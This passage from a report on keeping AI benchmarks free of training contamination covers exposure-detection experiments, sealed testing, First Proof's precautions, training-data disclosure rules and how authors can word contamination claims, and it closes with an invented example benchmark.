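Because the split is random, the halves differ in difficulty only by chance. If the model does clearly better on the half that the group sent, the provider most likely used text from that channel. The design also avoids the Harry Potter problem, because nobody else has seen the questions and written about them. The group has to keep both halves from reaching the provider any other way. If a colleague pastes some of the first half into another of the company's services, the experiment can no longer show which channel the text came from.

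The number of questions depends on the size of the effect. Let *p* be the model's score on the unsent half and *q* its score on the sent half, both as fractions. The number needed in each half is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

| Score without exposure | Score with exposure | Questions per half | Total |
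|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 385 | 770 |
| 50% | 55% | About 1,560 | About 3,120 |
| 50% | 51.5% | About 17,400 | About 34,800 |

A group of specialists could write 770 questions, but 3,120 is more than the public part of *Humanity's Last Exam* contains, and that exam had nearly 1,000 contributors. The case in the last row could easily happen. If a provider trains on a random 10% of its chats and the model gains 15 points on the questions it trains on, the average gain across the sent half is only 1.5 points. The experiment would then probably not detect the gain, even though the provider had trained on some of the group's questions.

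An outside group can improve its chances of detecting such training by running an open-weight model on its own computers to measure how hard each question is, pairing questions of similar difficulty, and sending the provider one from each pair. It can also send each question many times, which makes the provider more likely to select it for training. But a positive result would then show the effect of heavy use, which may differ from the effect of one researcher pasting a question once.

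The final test exposes the unsent half of the questions, so the group needs new unsent questions to test any model the provider trains later. It can still test several finished models with the same questions on the same day, because their training is already over.

A brief search found no one who has run such a test on a commercial model. The closest design is in *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), which proposes that an auditor open ordinary accounts with a provider, upload documents containing a hidden marker, ask questions about them, and rate the answers according to a planned bias. If the provider trained on those ratings, its model could behave differently when the marker appears. The researchers ran their experiments on a single machine with one graphics processor and controlled the training themselves.

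## How can a benchmark be kept clean, and what may its authors claim?

Outsiders can rarely detect a small leak, so a benchmark's authors have to prevent leaks, or at least record what they send and to whom. They can run the test in six ways.

| Arrangement | What it prevents | Whom the authors have to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using only APIs whose terms exclude training | Training on logs of the run | The provider, and whoever controls the account's settings | Very little |
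| Running downloadable models on their own computers | Exposure during the run | Nobody outside the group | Hardware, and no access to the best closed models |
| Testing one model per provider, then retiring the questions | Gains by later models from the first run's log | Everyone who had the questions before the run | A full set of questions for every round |
| Collecting new questions for every round | Gains from earlier rounds, including published ones | Whoever wrote the new questions | Scores that are hard to compare between rounds |
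| Generating variants from templates | Recall of memorized answers | Whoever holds the templates | Questions that all have the same solution |
| Sealed testing | The provider reading the questions | The makers of the chip or the cryptography | The provider has to take part |

None of the six can undo a leak that happened while the authors were still writing the questions.

### Open models

An open-weight model run on the group's own computers sends nothing back to its developer, but it may be much weaker than the best closed models. First Proof, which tests AI on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, found an extreme example of this gap in October 2026. Its *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists four systems that used closed models and one, Humanize, that ran on Kimi K3, an open-weight model the team served itself.

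First Proof (2026) reports that Humanize solved none of the ten problems, at a cost of about $2,000. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36, and the best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine for $1,888. If the organizers had refused to send their problems to any provider, they would have badly underestimated what AI can do in research mathematics. The gap is usually smaller. First Proof contrasts its result with Epoch AI's estimate that open models trailed by about four months on general benchmarks.

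### Retired questions and new ones

If authors retire their questions after one round, training on that round's log can't raise the next model's score. But 1,000 questions, used 200 at a time, last only five rounds, and some questions are slow to replace. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a typical mathematician might come up with and solve only a few suitable problems a year.

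New questions also make progress harder to measure. OpenAI's entry solved five problems in First Proof's second batch and seven in its third. With ten problems per batch, that difference has a standard error of about two problems from chance alone. The third batch also allowed longer proofs and introduced negative marks for wrong answers. Running the older model on the new problems would give a fairer comparison, but this is possible only while the provider still offers that model.

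Some projects collect questions that other people have just written. MathArena runs models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place. LemmaBench and arXivMath take problems from recent research papers, and both cite the risk of contamination as a reason, according to *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026). Collecting questions is cheaper than commissioning them, but the benchmark's authors don't know how the questions were developed. A mathematician who worked out a lemma with a chatbot's help may have exposed the lemma and its proof months before the paper appeared.

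Authors can retire their own questions but can't stop others from using them. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports a test of another system on First Proof's third batch, whose solutions came out on 14 October. The researchers ran the system offline and removed the statements that described the intended answers. Those precautions made sense so soon after publication, but they would do little to protect a test of a model trained in 2027, which could have learned the solutions during training.

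### Variants from a template

Truong and colleagues describe benchmarks that generate new questions from templates, so that a model is never tested on the same question twice. The farmer question could become a template with 10 to 30 crates, a price of 5 to 15 dollars and a stall cost of 10 to 40 dollars. That gives 21 × 11 × 31 = 7,161 different questions.

Variants are a good defense against memorized answers. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, models that had memorized a test scored about zero once the numbers changed. But every variant can be solved the same way, by multiplying the number of crates by the price and subtracting the cost of the stall. A provider could teach a model to solve all 7,161 variants by training it on a few worked examples, even if the model couldn't solve other problems of similar difficulty. Templates therefore protect a test best when its authors have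 many and keep replacing them.

### Sealed testing

Sealed testing lets an evaluator test a model without revealing its questions to the provider or seeing the model's weights. In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) built a system that can do this with confidential computing or cryptography.

Confidential computing uses a processor with a protected area, called an enclave, that even the computer's owner can't read. In outline, a test works like this:

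1. The evaluator and the provider agree on a short program that loads a model, gives it the questions, marks the answers and outputs a score. Both sides read the code.
2. One of them starts the program inside the enclave. The processor then signs a statement that contains a hash of the running code.
3. Both sides check the signature and compare the hash with that of the code they approved.
4. The provider encrypts the weights, and the evaluator encrypts the questions and answer key. Only the enclave has the keys to decrypt them.
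5. The program runs the test and releases only the score.
6. The enclave shuts down and erases its memory.

Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and read the program carefully, because one overlooked line that writes the questions to a file would defeat the arrangement. The evaluator also has to trust that the provider loaded the same model its customers use.

Cryptography removes the need for a special chip. Suppose the evaluator's question contains the number 7 and the model has to multiply it by a weight of 5. (In practice, a question enters a model as long lists of numbers.) One common method is as follows:

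1. A neutral helper picks two random numbers, 3 and 4. It gives the 3 to the evaluator and the 4 to the provider. It also splits their product, 12, at random into 10 for the evaluator and 2 for the provider.
2. The evaluator subtracts its random number from the question and sends the provider 7 − 3 = 4. The provider does the same with the weight and sends the evaluator 5 − 4 = 1.
3. The evaluator calculates 10 + (3 × 1) + (4 × 1) = 17. The provider calculates 2 + (4 × 4) = 18.

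The two results add up to 35, which is 7 × 5, yet neither side has learned the other's number. The two sides carry the 17 and the 18 separately into the next calculation and combine only the final result. The helper must not collude with either side. If it told the provider that the evaluator's random number was 3, the provider could add that to the 4 it had received and recover the evaluator's 7.

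A large model performs billions of multiplications for every word, and the two sides have to exchange messages throughout. Rajore and colleagues describe the overhead as negligible for confidential computing and "tractable" for cryptography, but a tractable overhead can still be large. Their result is from 2024, so it also can't establish how much overhead the cryptographic version would add with today's largest models.

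The bigger obstacle is getting the model's provider to cooperate. Anyone with an API key can test a closed model without asking the provider, but a sealed test requires the provider to load its most valuable property, the model, into a machine under an unusual agreement. Rajore and colleagues also discuss how an auditor could check the quality of a private benchmark.

### Precautions while writing

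Most of the precautions for the writing stage are cheap:

- Nobody drafts, translates or checks a question in a consumer chatbot. Anyone who wants a model's help uses an open-weight model on a local computer.
- The group marks answers with a program or a local model, so the answer key doesn't go to a provider.
- The answer key stays in an encrypted file, outside any folder that a coding agent can open.
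- Reviewers and colleagues receive only the questions they need, and agree to keep them out of AI tools.
- Whoever exposes a question records it the same day, with the account, its settings, the model, and whether the answer went too.

The record matters most, because people forget and account settings change. It also lets the authors remove the exposed questions later instead of throwing away the whole test.

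### What First Proof did

First Proof's organizers tightened their rules between batches. For the first batch, released in February 2026, they tested about 20 questions on models from Google and OpenAI. They switched off data sharing for training, but Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledge that Google would still store the questions for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. By their reading of the terms, OpenAI could keep de-identified chats for longer, and Google could keep chats for up to three years if human reviewers had read them. They tried to keep their solutions private throughout, posting them only in encrypted form until 13 February.

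Once the questions were public, anyone could try them, and nobody checked how they did so. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten questions. Outsiders could not establish what that model had trained on or when its training ended.

The second batch had stricter rules. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, asked contributors not to discuss their problems with any AI system before publication, except under zero data retention. Contributors also agreed not to work for AI companies during the project. In late April, they screened their problems on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through OpenRouter, a routing service, with zero data retention. Gilbert, in *First Proof, Second Proof*, estimates that about 20 problems were screened, so the three companies received roughly twice as many problems as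 the final benchmark contains.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wasn't available with zero data retention, so the organizers left it out of the screening. They included it in the scored test a month later, when secrecy mattered far less. Testing ended on 1 June, and First Proof published the problems and solutions on 10 June.

First Proof still had two weak points. It ran the tests on its own cloud account, but the participating teams supplied the API keys, so whether a provider could train on the problems depended on the settings of the teams' accounts. This hardly matters for problems that become public nine days later, but a project that plans to reuse its questions should supply its own keys. Several problems also came from papers in preparation with more than one author, and a rule for contributors doesn't automatically bind their coauthors. For example, Sucharit Sarkar contributed a problem from a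 paper he was writing with Robert Lipshitz and Lenhard Ng.

An unpublished problem can also be very close to published work. Richard Schwartz contributed a variation on a theorem he had published in 2025. Three of the four systems solved it by adapting his published proof, and several solutions reused phrases from his paper without citing it. Schwartz had foreseen that a system might do this, and it isn't contamination, because the paper doesn't contain the test question. But readers who see the word "unpublished" may assume the models had nothing so similar to work from.

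### "We used only the API"

Authors sometimes argue that they can't have leaked their test because they sent it only through an API whose terms exclude training on submitted data. This argument is easiest to judge using a real experiment. *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of wording requests to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 150 programming tasks in which it is easy to write insecure code.

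The argument is fairly strong for an experiment like this. GPT-4 came out two weeks after OpenAI stopped training on API data by default, so any ordinary API test of GPT-4 falls under the newer terms. Tony and colleagues also checked the code with Bandit and CodeQL, two programs that scan for security flaws, so they didn't need to send an answer key to a judge model.

Even so, readers have to trust that OpenAI complied and that the account's owner had left data sharing off. A paper can address the second doubt by giving the date when the owner checked the settings.

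Other people's copies are a harder problem. Tony and colleagues took their 150 tasks from LLMSecEval, an existing dataset. Anyone else who had the dataset could paste the tasks into ChatGPT, where the API's terms don't apply. Using only the API is therefore good evidence that the study itself didn't leak the tasks, but weak evidence that the next model hasn't seen them. Researchers who create a new private benchmark have better grounds for claiming that later models haven't seen it, provided they know everyone who has a copy.

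### What providers have to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. The form covers every stage of training, including post-training, and has a field for the latest date on which the provider collected data. It also has yes/no questions on whether the provider trained on users' interactions with the model and whether it trained on user data from its other products and services.

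For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI answers "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, where it names ChatGPT and Codex. The "no" therefore doesn't rule out training on users' prompts. The most likely explanation is that "the model" means GPT-6 Astra, which reached the European market only after the date of its last training data. Conversations with earlier models would then count as data from other products. The form has no separate line for API traffic that customers have agreed to share.

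Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists user chats with its Gemini apps as training data. Google gives Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge cutoff as the latest date of data collection. The summary also covers a family of later models, up to Gemini 3.5 Flash, so a benchmark author can't use it to find out when the post-training data for any of them ends.

Even a fully completed form wouldn't show whether a provider trained on a particular benchmark, because the European Commission doesn't require providers to identify specific works or give the proportions of different sources. Its AI Office, which enforces the rule, will not check whether a provider trained on particular content. The Commission does recommend that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they collected training data from a given web domain. That could help an author whose test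 is on a public website, but the recommendation is voluntary and doesn't cover logs.

Providers also have some incentive to fill in the form badly or late. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The AI Accountability Lab complains in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that the documents are very hard to find. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that nobody outside the companies audits the answers.

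California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including when they collected the data and whether they bought or licensed it. The summary covers datasets, not individual items. System cards, the reports that providers publish with new models, can be more detailed, but Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 lists only the general methods used to filter training data.

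No law or routine document examined here lets an author check whether a particular benchmark is in a provider's training data. A provider could offer such a check without asking for the questions. The author would send hashes of every eight-word run in the test, and the provider would compare them with hashes of its training text and report the number of matches. The author would have to trust the provider's count. The hashes would also need extra protection. Consecutive runs share seven words, so anyone who worked out one run could find the next word by trying each word in the dictionary until the hash matched.

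### Wording the claim

"Uncontaminated" is a claim about a provider's training data, which a benchmark's authors normally can't see. They can better support claims about what they did themselves. Abouzaid and colleagues, for example, wrote that their answers had "never appeared on the internet, in talks, or in any public forum". The wordings below run roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Wording | Evidence needed | What it leaves open |
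|---|---|---|
| "We did not find the questions on the public web." | Dated searches for phrases from every question | All non-public data |
| "We wrote the questions after the model's latest reported training data." | Dated drafts, and a date from the provider that includes post-training | Unreported updates, and older material behind the questions |
| "We sent the questions only through accounts that excluded training." | The terms on that day, and the owner's check of the settings | The provider's compliance, and copies that other people hold |
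| "We sent the questions only under zero data retention." | The provider's written approval for that model and service | The provider's compliance, and exceptions such as flagged text |
| "We had never sent the questions to any provider before this run." | A record of exposures, and a statement from everyone who had a copy | Mistakes in the record, and every later model |

The second wording can be as good as the last if the provider's date covers all its training data, but it relies on the provider's word rather than the authors'. Several wordings can apply to one benchmark, because its authors may have sent drafts to one company and nothing to another. The last wording is true only once for each provider.

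Take an invented benchmark, FerryBench, with 240 questions about planning ferry timetables. Six authors wrote it between March and May 2026 and kept this record:

| Date in 2026 | What they sent | Who received it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April | 12 draft questions, no answers | OpenAI, through an author's personal ChatGPT account | Training allowed |
| 8 June | 10 other questions, with answers | Two outside reviewers | Written promise not to use AI tools |
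| 21 September | All 240 questions, no answers | OpenAI, through its API, to test GPT-6 Astra | Owner confirmed that data sharing was off |
| 21 September | All 240 questions, no answers | Anthropic, through its API, to test Claude Fable 5.1 | Commercial terms, no feedback sent, stored for at least 30 days |

They also tested Kimi K3 on their university's computers and marked all the answers with their own program. The April drafts are the only real concern. OpenAI dates GPT-6 Astra's latest training data to 6 August, so the model could have trained on them. They make up 5% of the test, and a gain of 15 points on those questions would raise the total score by 0.75 points. The authors' exposure statement could read:

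On 18 September 2026, the authors searched the web for phrases from all 240 questions and found no matches. Before the scored run, OpenAI had received drafts of 12 questions through a ChatGPT account that allowed training. All six authors and both reviewers signed statements that no other provider had received any question. The paper reports GPT-6 Astra's score on all 240 questions and on the 228 that OpenAI had not received. Since 21 September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have each received all the questions, without the answers, so these statements do not cover either company's later models.
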